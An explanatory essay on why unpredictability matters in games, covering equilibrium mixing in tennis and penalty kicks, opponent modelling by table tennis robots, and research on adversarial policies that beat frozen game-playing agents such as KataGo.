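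In ball games, the receiver can watch the shot before replying, but may not have time to act on what they see. In men's professional tennis, a serve takes 0.45 seconds to reach its first bounce, according to *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023). In football, a penalty kick reaches the goal in 408 to 620 milliseconds, while the goalkeeper needs 700 to 1,000 milliseconds to get to the ball, according to *Practice (Doesn´t) Make Perfect Shooters*. A goalkeeper who waited for the kick could predict where the ball would land with 98 percent accuracy (*Action Intentions, Predictive Processing, and Mind Reading*) but would usually arrive too late.

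So receivers commit early, on partial evidence. *Anticipating the Direction of Soccer Penalty Shots* found that professional goalkeepers started moving 0.22 seconds before the kick on average, although people watching videos predicted the direction better when they saw more of the run-up. Some kickers watch the goalkeeper during the run-up and decide late. In *The Interplay of Goalkeepers and Penalty Takers Affects Their Chances of Success*, such kickers scored 82 percent of the time when the goalkeeper moved early, compared with 75 percent overall. Treating both players as choosing at the same time is therefore an approximation, and it works best for the fastest shots. Table tennis has the same time pressure, which is why forecasts made before the opponent's hit helped Etaat and colleagues' simulated arm return fast balls.

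In chess and Go, both players see the whole position and take turns. With one move left, the player to move can pick the best one, and randomising cannot beat it. The player moving before that can predict this choice and also pick a single best move. As long as the rules force every game to end, the same reasoning applies to every earlier move, back to the opening position. A perfect player can therefore be deterministic and still secure the value of the game against an opponent who has read its program.

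Opponents have beaten very strong Go programs by steering them into positions that the programs evaluate incorrectly. Randomising between moves would not correct those evaluations.

Randomness helped the robot that could not tell two places apart, even without an opponent, but memory is a better remedy in such cases. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives a similar example, in which an agent has two actions and each time it picks the right one, the other becomes right. A wrong choice loses as much as a right one earns, so tossing a coin only breaks even on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and earn the reward on every turn after the first. Against a person, though, strict alternation would soon become very easy to exploit.

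### The proportions professionals use

Professional sport is one place to test whether skilled players mix this way. Walker and Wooders modelled the tennis serve as a game in which the server chooses where to aim. In their hypothetical but realistic example, a server who aims left wins 58 percent of points when the receiver leans left and 79 percent when the receiver leans right. A server who aims right wins 73 percent against a left lean and 49 percent against a right lean. At equilibrium, the server aims left 53 percent of the time and wins 65 percent of points.

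A server who always went left against a receiver who knew it would win 58 percent of points, down from 65 percent. Tennis scoring widens that gap because a player needs at least four points and a lead of two to win a game. If the server's chance of winning were the same on every point, the drop would cut the share of service games won from about 83 to 69 percent.

Walker and Wooders could not see which way receivers were leaning, so they could not calculate the equilibrium for real players. Instead, they tested whether serves to the left and right won equally often, as they should in equilibrium, when the receiver mixes correctly. Similarly, both of the robot's shots win with probability 0.55 when its opponent leans left half the time. The test therefore uses data on serves to check the receiver's mixing.

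Walker and Wooders used videotapes of ten long tennis matches between top men to sort 3,026 first serves into 40 groups, by match, server and side of the court. The server's win rates for serves to the left and right differed significantly at the 5 percent level in only one group, when chance alone would produce about two. That fits the theory, but the test could easily have missed real mistakes. In Walker and Wooders' example, receivers should lean left two thirds of the time. If they leaned left only half the time, the server would win 68.5 percent of points when serving in one direction and 61 percent in the other. In simulations, the test on all 40 groups failed to detect this mistake 42 percent of the time. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) points out that the two win rates differed by five percentage points or more in 29 of the 40 groups.

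Penalty kicks gave a similar result. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that kickers' chances of scoring were statistically identical across directions. *Game Plan* (2020) repeated the analysis with 12,399 kicks, up from 1,417. When it divided the goal into the kicker's natural side (including the centre) and the less natural side, neither kickers nor goalkeepers could have gained more than about 0.4 percentage points by changing how often they chose each. Goalkeepers dived to the less natural side 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.8 percent at equilibrium.

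The fit to equilibrium was worse when left, centre and right were counted as separate choices. Kickers aimed at the centre 6 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in equilibrium, and goalkeepers stayed there 9 percent of the time, compared with 18. Given *Game Plan*'s scoring rates and the goalkeepers' actual choices, a kick down the middle would have scored about 89 percent of the time, against 82 or 83 percent for the sides. Kickers could apparently have scored more by aiming at the centre more often.

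But Avugos, Azar and colleagues (2026), in *Gender differences in soccer penalty shootouts*, found almost the reverse. They used video to measure where 727 shootout kicks crossed the goal line. Men scored on 68 percent of kicks to the middle third and 75 percent of kicks to the sides, while women scored on 54 and 79 percent. Different definitions of "centre" probably explain much of the disagreement. Earlier researchers judged the centre by eye, whereas the middle third is 2.44 metres wide, which is wide enough to include weak shots meant for a corner. Any finding that players are at equilibrium depends on how the researcher groups their choices.

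Much larger tennis datasets have not settled the matter. Gauriot and colleagues used ball-tracking records of nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. They still could not reject equal win rates for men. For women, they found strong evidence of unequal rates when the receiver ranked below the median, but no clear evidence when the receiver ranked above it. They suggest that leaning the wrong way hurts men more because men's serves are faster, which gives men more reason to learn.

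*Minimax Under Pressure* studied ten of the best servers in men's tennis from 2010 to 2015 and separated points at which the server was in danger of losing the game from the rest. With this split, the combined test rejected the simple theory that players mix serve directions the same way at every score and win equally often with each. Without it, the same test found little evidence against the theory. Eight of the ten tended to save their better serves for the dangerous points. That makes them more predictable when it matters most, although it may be sensible if receivers get used to a serve by seeing it often.

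*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) presents the sharpest challenge. The researchers included serves aimed at the receiver's body, accounted for the score and the previous two serves, and measured the chance of winning the whole service game instead of the single point. They rejected the hypothesis of equal win rates across serve directions for most of the elite players they studied. They then calculated each server's best response to the receiver's estimated behaviour. Rafael Nadal's best response to Novak Djokovic would raise his share of service games won from 71 to 91.5 percent.

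If all points were alike, that would mean winning about 71 points in 100 on serve instead of 59, a large gain from redirecting serves alone. The estimate also assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving as before. Like the robot's 0.60, Nadal's calculated strategy is a deterministic reply to someone else's habit. Anderson and colleagues warn players against adopting such strategies because the receiver would eventually learn them. They also accept that only trials on court could show whether the gains are real.

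### The order of the choices

Mixing requires choosing each option in the right proportion and making each choice independent of the ones before it. People find independence hard. The tennis players in Walker and Wooders' study switched direction too often for their serves to be random, and people make the same mistake when they try to produce random sequences in laboratories.

The aiming game shows roughly how much predictability can lower a robot's score. Suppose the robot aims left 37.5 percent of the time overall, but only 25 percent of the time after a left shot and 45 percent after a right. It then switches sides about a fifth more often than it would if each shot were independent of the last. An opponent who only tallies the shots will find nothing to exploit, but one who remembers the last shot can lean right after a left and left after a right, which holds the robot to about 0.51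 instead of 0.55.

Gauriot and colleagues also found that players' serves depended on their earlier ones. The dependence was stronger for women than for men, and stronger for lower-ranked men than for higher-ranked men. Palacios-Huerta found no such dependence in penalty kicks. Long gaps between kicks may help players avoid it, since they have no recent choice to react against.

A pattern in the sequence is not always a mistake. Anderson and colleagues argue that a serve may go better, or be easier to return, if the last one went to the same place. The chances in the table then change from point to point, and so do the best probabilities. This reason for a pattern would not apply to a robot whose accuracy was the same on every shot.

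In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt (2009) studied more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. They found that pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too little, and both switched too often from one type of pitch or play to another. By a rough calculation, correcting these errors could be worth up to two extra wins a year to a baseball team and more than half a win a season to a football team. Only part of that gain would come from being less predictable; the rest would come from a better overall mix of pitches and plays.

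### Opponents who never notice

Predictable habits may do little harm in practice, because opponents often fail to exploit them. In penalty shootouts, goalkeepers who have faced several kicks to one side tend to dive to the other, according to a Scientific American report on a study by Erman Misirlisoy and Patrick Haggard. Kickers could have exploited this by shooting to the same side again, but they did not. Avugos and colleagues call such failures by experienced kickers the most surprising finding in this line of research. If Anderson and colleagues' results are correct, some of the world's best tennis servers have missed large gains for years.

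A policy with an exploitability of 0.25 may never meet an opponent who makes the best reply to it. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably, but this does not mean that highly exploitable ones tend to lose.

An opponent can do damage without finding the perfect reply, though. If the robot always aims left, its chance of winning falls by five percentage points for every ten-point increase in how often the opponent leans left. An opponent with only a vague sense that the ball usually goes left might lean that way 60 percent of the time instead of 40. That would reduce the robot's chance from 0.60 to 0.50, which is already below what the equilibrium strategy would win.

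Opponents' patterns are also unusually hard to learn in shootouts. Misirlisoy and Haggard suggest that kickers miss the pattern because each takes a shot alone, whereas the goalkeeper takes part in every kick (Discover's *In Shootouts, Goalkeepers Fall Prey to Flawed Logic*). Tennis players play hundreds of points against the same opponent, and they sometimes do notice patterns. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe's serves from the left side of the court went to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time overall, but only 20 percent of the time when McEnroe was down 30–40. According to *Minimax Under Pressure*, by the end of the fourth-set tie-break Borg was moving across to the backhand side before McEnroe served. Borg narrowly lost the tie-break, but won the match in the fifth set with a series of forehand returns from that side. This is one match interpreted decades later, so it illustrates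 the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

The same paper reports that most elite tennis players now use data analysis to predict opponents. Fewer habits may therefore go unnoticed than in Borg's day. A robot with a frozen policy is easier to study than any of these players, because anyone with access to a copy can practise against it as often as they like.

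## How opponents learn and beat a fixed policy

An opponent can beat a fixed policy by playing against it or watching it, building a model of how it chooses, finding a reply that does well against those choices, and repeating that reply for as long as it keeps winning. Some opponents skip the model and search for a winning reply by trial and error. Trial and error can find any reply that wins, including one that exploits a blind spot, whereas a model helps an opponent exploit only the choices it can predict.

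### What an opponent needs

An opponent can detect a strong habit much sooner than a weak one. If a robot aims left five times in a row, its opponent has reason to doubt that it is choosing sides by coin toss, because a coin would give that result only 3 percent of the time. If the robot aims left 60 percent of the time, the opponent needs to see about 150 shots to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

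These counts assume that the robot's choice does not depend on the situation. If it does, the opponent needs a separate count for each kind of situation, and must first find out which differences between situations affect the choice. This is much easier with a copy of the policy, because the opponent can replay the same ball many times, which is impossible in a match. Dong and colleagues measured their policy's habits this way. They took an observation, changed only the opponent's position or only the previous target, and drew 500 choices for each version.

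Researchers classify attacks by how much access they require. With black-box access, an opponent can play against the policy and observe what it does. With gray-box access, they can also give the policy any situation and read its output. With white-box access, they can also read the policy's network weights.

A frozen policy also makes a good reply easier to find. Let $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the opponent plays $a$ and the policy plays $b$. If the policy $\pi$ never changes, the opponent can average over its choices:

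$$T_\pi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

Fixing the policy leaves the opponent with a one-player problem, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Policies*. A robot training against a frozen opponent faces the same kind of problem, so the methods that trained the policy will also train an opponent to beat it. The opponent doesn't have to know $\pi$ or $T$, because it can learn from the results of games by reinforcement learning. The winning reply can itself be fixed and deterministic.

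The last step, repetition, works only while the policy stays fixed, as policies often do. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers usually test a model for a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) add in *SUB-PLAY* that a company selling walking robots or drones cannot let them experiment once customers have them, because they might break or crash. Months or years may pass between updates, and an opponent who learns to beat one unit can beat every unit that runs the same policy.

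### Forecasting where a serve will go

An early table tennis robot used forecasts against people. Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2011) describe it in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*. The robot arm accelerated too slowly to cover the whole table once a serve was on its way, so it had to take up a forehand, middle or backhand stance before the server hit the ball. The program that planned its swings estimated, from 600 recorded serves by different people, how often each stance would allow a successful return. The results, in percent, were:

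| Stance | Serve to the right | Serve to the left | Serve to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehand | 65 | 6 | 52 |
| Middle | 41 | 56 | 74 |
| Backhand | 4 | 39 | 12 |

The middle stance does better than the backhand stance against every serve, so the robot has no reason to use the backhand stance. To protect itself against the worst case, it should take the forehand stance 21 percent of the time and the middle stance 79 percent. It then returns at least 46 percent of serves wherever they go.

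The robot can return more serves if it knows the server's habits. If 80 percent of serves go to the right and the rest split evenly between the other two regions, the forehand stance returns 58 percent of them, compared with 48 percent for the safe mix. But the forehand stance returns only 6 percent of serves to the left, so it is risky if the robot has misread the server.

Wang, Boularias and colleagues dealt with this risk by having the robot prepare for a whole set of possible servers. Let $\tilde p$ be the frequencies with which the server has used the three regions so far. The robot considers every set of serving probabilities $p$ that satisfies

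$$\sum_a \tilde p(a)\ln\frac{\tilde p(a)}{p(a)}\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(N+1)-\ln\delta}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of serves seen. The left-hand side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $p$ matches the observed frequencies and grows as the two move apart. If the server's habits are steady, the true probabilities lie in this set with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The robot then picks the stance probabilities that give the best result against the worst server in the set. At first it plays the safe mix. As $N$ grows, the set shrinks and the robot moves towards the best response.

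This caution slows the robot's adaptation. Suppose 80 of the first 100 serves go to the right. Even with the largest $\delta$ that the team's rule permits, $1/(N+1)$, the robot must allow for a server who goes right only 55 percent of the time. The forehand stance is the best choice only when more than 60 percent of serves go right, if the others split evenly, so 100 serves are not enough for the robot to commit to it fully. After 1,000 serves at the same rate, the lower limit would rise from 55 to 71 percent.

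Three volunteers then served more than 100 balls each. For every serve, the planner used the ball's path to calculate whether each stance would have allowed a return. One volunteer spread serves about evenly over the table, and the robot soon settled on the middle stance. Another strongly favoured the right, and the robot shifted gradually towards the forehand stance.

The third volunteer favoured the middle and right, then deliberately changed to the middle and left after about 85 serves. The robot's results dropped. One version of the program used a statistical test to compare recent serves with older ones. It detected the change after about 100 serves, went back to the safe mix and started counting again. Over the whole session, it had a better average than both a version without the test and a robot that always took the same stance.

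Being predictable hurt the volunteer who favoured the right. The one who spread serves evenly was as hard to predict as possible across three regions, but this was not the best way to serve either, because it sent a third of the serves to the middle, where the robot is strongest. Based on the robot's success rates, it would return 57 percent of evenly spread serves by always taking the middle stance. A server who sent about two thirds to the right, one third to the left and none to the middle would hold it to 46 percent.

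A short companion paper, *Modeling Opponent Actions for Table-Tennis Playing Robot* (2011), mentions that the robot had no information on whether a server was trying to beat it. The volunteers were not professionals hiding their intentions, and three people are too few to show how well the method would work in general. But their serves show that a simple tally can find a strong preference within a single session.

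### The forecaster's own habits

A player who exploits an opponent's habit usually forms a new habit by doing so. Wang, Boularias and colleagues showed this with rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win and minus 1 for a loss. Against an opponent who plays rock 80 percent of the time and the other moves 10 percent each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.7 per round. If the opponent switches to playing scissors 80 percent of the time, always playing paper loses an average of 0.7 per round. In their simulation, the opponent made this switch after 1,000 rounds. The program with the statistical test recovered much sooner than the one without, though it had to collect new data in blocks of 256 rounds.

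*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) likewise argues that in poker, a strategy built to exploit an opponent may itself be exploitable without a guarantee on its worst case. Its algorithms start from a strategy close to equilibrium and depart from it only in ways that don't make the worst case worse. This limits what the player can win from a weak opponent but protects against one who is only pretending to be weak.

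Human opponents of a robot with a fixed policy need less of this protection and can commit fully to the best response, because the policy will not change when they change their play. A robot that models its opponents is harder to exploit this way, since its responses change as it collects data.

### Newer ways to forecast

The 2011 robot learned about each server from scratch, but some recent systems do most of their learning before a match. Etaat and colleagues trained a model on many professionals' matches, so it could forecast a shot without a tally of one opponent's past choices. In their simulation, the robot arm moved towards the ball's expected position 0.2 seconds before the opponent hit it, a substantial head start given that professionals in the recordings hit the ball every 0.56 seconds on average.

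The arm, which blocked balls without swinging at them, returned 49.9 percent of fast balls without the forecasts and 59.0 percent with them. With perfect knowledge of the ball's future path, it would have returned 64.5 percent, so the forecasts provided about three fifths of the gain that perfect foresight could give this arm.

The predictions helped even though they were often vague. The model gave a region where the ball was likely to be, and for shots to the far left or right this region usually covered most of the table. When the region leaned to one side, it was the correct side more than 85 percent of the time. The researchers had the arm shift only part of the way from its central position, which worked better than moving to the middle of the predicted region. An opponent can therefore benefit from predicting shots without being sure where the next one will go.

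The reconstruction usually left out the last shot if the losing player never touched it, so the model was trained on few outright winning shots. The test exchanges also came from the same collection of matches as the training data. A forecaster trained on people might do worse against a robot that moves differently, as Ace does.

Many table tennis robots still make little use of their opponents' behaviour. *Whole Body Model Predictive Control for Spin-Aware Quadrupedal Table Tennis* (2025) presents a four-legged robot with an arm that can sustain rallies of more than ten hits per player, and describes useful information from the opponent's motions as an important part of future systems. Dong and colleagues' humanoid receives no information about its opponent's posture or identity, so it can't prepare for a particular person's habits or notice when that person has learned the robot's habits.

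What an opponent should forecast also depends on the game. Predicting the next move is enough in rock-paper-scissors, but a chess player who foresees only the next move may still lose to a ten-move plan. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks to predict the opponents' actions, what the opponents could observe, the future state of the game, and the agent's own future reward. Another network learned how much weight to give each prediction. The combination matched or beat earlier methods in several tests, including simplified poker and a football game with six opponents.

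In these tests, the agent played a fixed set of opponents that did not learn during play. The results are therefore relevant to beating frozen policies, but less relevant to long matches in which both players adapt. Mohan predicts that adaptive opponents would exploit the tennis agent's repetitive defence and force it to vary its shots, but leaves training against them to future work.

### Training an opponent for one target

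An opponent can also practise against a policy without making an explicit forecast. *Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play* (Mahjourian, Miikkulainen and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of practice to table tennis in a virtual-reality simulation. Models trained on about 7,000 recorded human shots predicted how the ball would fly and bounce off a racket, so the agent could focus on strategy. In cooperative games, where both sides tried to keep the ball in play, the agent learned to prolong rallies after about 24,000 strikes.

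In adversarial play, a learner reportedly won by sending the ball over an opponent whose policy was frozen. A ball out of reach wins the point even if the opponent expects it, and the learner doesn't need to predict the opponent's next shot to play it. The opponent's weakness therefore looks like a blind spot, or simply a limit of its reach. An opponent that kept learning might have stood further back, but the frozen one could not adapt and would keep losing to the same ball.

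Gleave and colleagues studied such weaknesses in four contests between simulated robots: a penalty shootout, a race in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, and two sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots. The victims were policies that earlier researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversarial policy solely to beat it. The adversary had black-box access to the victim and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent as many as the victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

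In the race, the trained blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blocker's share of wins, in percent, changed as follows:

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
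|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 78 |
| Adversarial | 86 | 1 |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did much worse against an ordinary blocker but won almost every time against the adversary. Hiding the blocker doesn't make the runner harder to predict, and may make it easier, because the runner can no longer react. If the adversary had been winning by predicting the runner's moves, it should have kept winning. Its success depended on the runner seeing its body and responding badly.

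The runner also had a stochastic policy, choosing its movements at random from learned probabilities. This did not protect it, because seeing the adversary changed those probabilities. Recordings of activity inside the victims' networks are consistent with this explanation. Adversaries produced activity very unlike that seen against ordinary opponents, and usually less typical than that produced by an opponent moving at random.

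Strange behaviour alone rarely beat the victims in the race or in sumo, where opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1 percent of the time. In the penalty shootout, such opponents won 30 to 50 percent of the time, which suggests that some of those victims were weak to begin with.

The attack did not always work well. In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of bouts, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent, fewer than an ordinary opponent did. The attack also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because a four-legged opponent's position takes only 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for a humanoid, which leaves an adversary fewer ways to confuse the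 victim.

Further training against the adversary cut its win rate from 87 to about 10 percent. But a runner that practised only against this adversary could no longer play well against ordinary blockers. One that practised against both did better, though it still lost 57 percent of races to the ordinary blocker, up from 48. When the researchers repeated the attack against these retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first. They won by lying where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining seems to have removed one weakness but left a more physical one.

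An attacker may not need full information, or even access to the target. Ma and colleagues trained adversaries that saw only part of the playing area in two simulated team games. They trained separate policies depending on how many of the victim's team members were in view, which worked better than the standard attack. Retraining the victims was not an adequate defence, and switching between several policies helped only moderately. Lim and Soh (2022) found in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that adversaries trained against one victim could also work against others, so an attacker could practise on a substitute.

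### How a weak Go player beat KataGo

The simulated robots were worse at their sports than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. The Go program KataGo offers a test of this explanation, because it plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The program then searches possible continuations before moving. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program looks at per move.

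In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo by playing against a frozen copy to which they had gray-box access. The adversary started against weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo.

Their first adversary used 0.13 percent as much training compute as KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search by getting the program to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

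The researchers repeated the attack against the patched program and found something much harder to fix. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large group of stones in a loop, then captured the whole group. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It also beat the original, unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins (percent) | Games |
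|---|---|---|
| No search | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82 | 50 |
| 10 million | 72 | 50 |

More search reduced KataGo's losses to the adversary but did not come close to preventing them at any practical speed. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 search visits per move, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits and did no better with more.

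The same adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It learned one way to make KataGo blunder and is otherwise a poor player.

The way KataGo lost clearly points to a blind spot. For most of a losing game, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the loop. Predictable moves would not explain why KataGo misjudged a fully visible position so badly.

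One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the same idea without help from a computer. On a public server, the expert won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo program that someone else was running. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people used similar attacks to beat several other leading programs. They could not consult those programs' networks to find out the next move, but they only needed to know which kind of position the programs misjudged.

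The adversary planned its moves by using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and the quality of these predictions sometimes made a large difference. When KataGo used a small search of eight visits, the early-passing adversary won 88 percent of games if it simulated that search exactly, but only 15 percent if it assumed that KataGo was not searching. Some random variation in KataGo's moves might therefore have made this attack harder, but it would not have taught KataGo when passing was safe.

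The loop attack depended less on exact predictions of the opponent's moves. Without further training, the adversary beat two other strong programs, Leela Zero in 6.1 percent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 percent, even though it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. A player this weak should almost never beat programs of that strength, so even these low rates suggest that programs trained by different teams share the same blind spot.

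### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions with dangerous loops. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo with only 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. The retrained adversary won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops but in a slightly different way.

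Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more loop positions. They also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Finally, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why KataGo misjudged large loops.

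None of the defences stopped an adversary that had trained against the defended program:

| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of stones | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary of the cycle | Loop | 65,536 | 42 |
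| KataGo after nine rounds, new adversary | Loop | 512 | 81 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new adversary | Loop | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78 |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake. Training this adversary took about 6 percent of the computing power used to train the version of KataGo that it beat.

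The vision transformer played at about the level of top humans when it had enough time to search, and won two of three games against professionals. It also lost to adversaries, so the convolutional network can't be the sole cause of the loop problem. Even the original adversary, which had never played against the transformer before, won 2.5 percent of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself may seldom meet the positions it misjudges, because its opponent has the same flaw and is unlikely to steer the game towards them.

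In each round of the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat its current adversary in more than 95 percent of games, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But the next adversary needed only a different loop, perhaps with another shape or a smaller group of stones inside, to start winning again. People barely notice these differences and can defend against one version about as easily as another. KataGo seems to have learned about particular loops without learning the general rule, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

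The repairs still increased the computing needed for an attack. The new adversary in the table used less than 5 percent of the defended program's training compute and beat it most of the time at 512 visits, but almost never at 4,096. Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A defence might succeed if researchers found a way to generate a wide range of attacks for the program to practise on with less computing.

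These results cover programs up to May 2024 and don't show how well versions trained since then would hold up. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the defended program keep learning while others try to beat it. Continued learning would remove the fixed target that all these attacks relied on. An opponent might still find a winning line, but couldn't count on it working in the next game.

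## Table tennis matches between robots and people

The adversaries that beat simulated robots and Go programs practised against frozen copies of them for a very long time, but a person playing a robot at a real table may have only a few short games to find a weakness. Google DeepMind in 2024 and Sony AI in 2026 reported enough matches to give some idea of what people find under those conditions. Both teams had their robots choose among several skills partly at random, to make them harder to predict.

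### Seventeen skills and a weighted draw

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot that played competitive games against strangers at the level of a solid amateur. The robot was an industrial arm with six joints, mounted on two sliding rails. It had 17 skills, each a small neural network that set the speed of the joints 50 times a second. Four returned serves and 13 played rally shots. Eleven of the 17 were forehands.

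The team first trained general forehand and backhand networks in simulation, then trained copies of them with different rewards or different balls to produce skills such as aiming left or hitting fast. Each stroke had its own network, so improving the forehand could not cause it to replace the backhand, which had happened with Gao and colleagues' robot. The team trained the networks by evolutionary search, and two runs with the same reward could produce different habits. It wanted varied styles of play, so it kept any strong result, even if the robot already had a similar skill.

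A separate controller picked one skill each time the opponent hit the ball. In a rally, it first used a small network to choose between forehand and backhand. It then looked up how well each skill on that side had done against similar balls, and five hand-written rules each nominated a candidate. One rule favoured fast shots, for example, and another aimed at whichever side the opponent had been weaker on. Finally, the controller drew from the shortlist, playing candidate $i$ with probability

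$$p_i=\frac{e^{H_i+R_i}}{\sum_j e^{H_j+R_j}},$$

where $R_i$ is the estimated chance that the skill returns this ball and $H_i$ is a preference that the controller adjusts during the match. If two candidates have equal preferences and return rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the robot plays the better one only 55 percent of the time. The choice in rallies was therefore properly random.

The preferences started at the same values for every opponent and carried over from one game to the next. After each rally shot, the controller updated its preference for the skill it had used, according to whether the ball had landed on the table. This is the same kind of learning rule as in the forehand and backhand example, but it ran during the match. The draw spread out the robot's choices, while the updates shifted them towards the skills that most often landed the ball on the table. Three games were too few for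 the updates to overcome this spread. Preferences for forehand skills often changed by half or more, but those for backhand skills changed by only a few percent.

Landing the ball is also an odd measure of success against an opponent who can predict shots. If the opponent saw a shot coming and smashed it, the shot still counted as a success because it had landed, and the failure counted against the skill that then failed to return the smash.

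The controller did not randomise its choice of skill when returning serves. It chose forehand or backhand, classified the serve as topspin or underspin, and used the one skill trained for that combination. The robot could not serve, so the human started every point in the main study. D'Ambrosio and colleagues' counts for the individual skills add up to 1,903 serve returns and 1,186 rally shots, so about 62 percent of the robot's shots used a skill chosen without randomisation.

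The rally skills were also less varied in matches than in simulation. The average landing points of the nine forehand rally skills spanned 66 centimetres of the table's roughly 150-centimetre width in simulation, but 41 centimetres in matches. The two forehands trained to aim right landed, on average, in much the same area as the general-purpose ones. Randomising between skills that send the ball to the same place does little to confuse an opponent. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute the differences between simulation and matches to imperfect simulation and to the harder balls that competitive players sent.

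### What stronger players found

A professional coach sorted 59 volunteers by ability, and 29 of them came back to play three games each against the robot. They could not win or lose points directly on the serve. The robot won 13 of the 29 matches and 49 percent of the points:

| Level of opponent | Matches won by the robot (percent) | Points won by the robot (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100 | 72 |
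| Intermediate | 55 | 50 |
| Advanced and above | 0 | 34 |

The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player. Intermediate players did better in the second game, and the robot recovered somewhat in the third. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that people needed a game to get used to the robot, that the more skilled ones then found its weak points, and that the robot's updated preferences helped it recover. This explanation fits the results, but there were no matches in which the preferences stayed fixed, so the recovery could have had other causes, such as players getting tired.

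Before the study, the team had listed four weaknesses: heavy underspin, very fast balls, very low balls, and balls that landed close to the net. Skilled players mostly found the first. Those who mentioned underspin when describing their tactics in the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won their matches. They were also better players overall, so the tactic alone doesn't explain their wins. But the robot's return rates confirm the weakness. It returned about half the balls with a little underspin and almost none with a lot, but 60 percent of balls with topspin of about 13 turns a second.

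The robot struggled with underspin, partly because of a safety rule. To protect the equipment, the software kept the bat from getting too close to the table, and balls with heavy underspin stay low. A player can exploit this weakness by chopping the ball low, without predicting the robot's returns, so choosing skills at random gives little protection against a ball that none of them can reach.

The robot had two skills for underspin serves, but its spin detector recognised only 40 percent of such serves in tests before the study. In a smaller trial with five players, where the human's serves could win points outright, the robot won one match and 43 percent of points.

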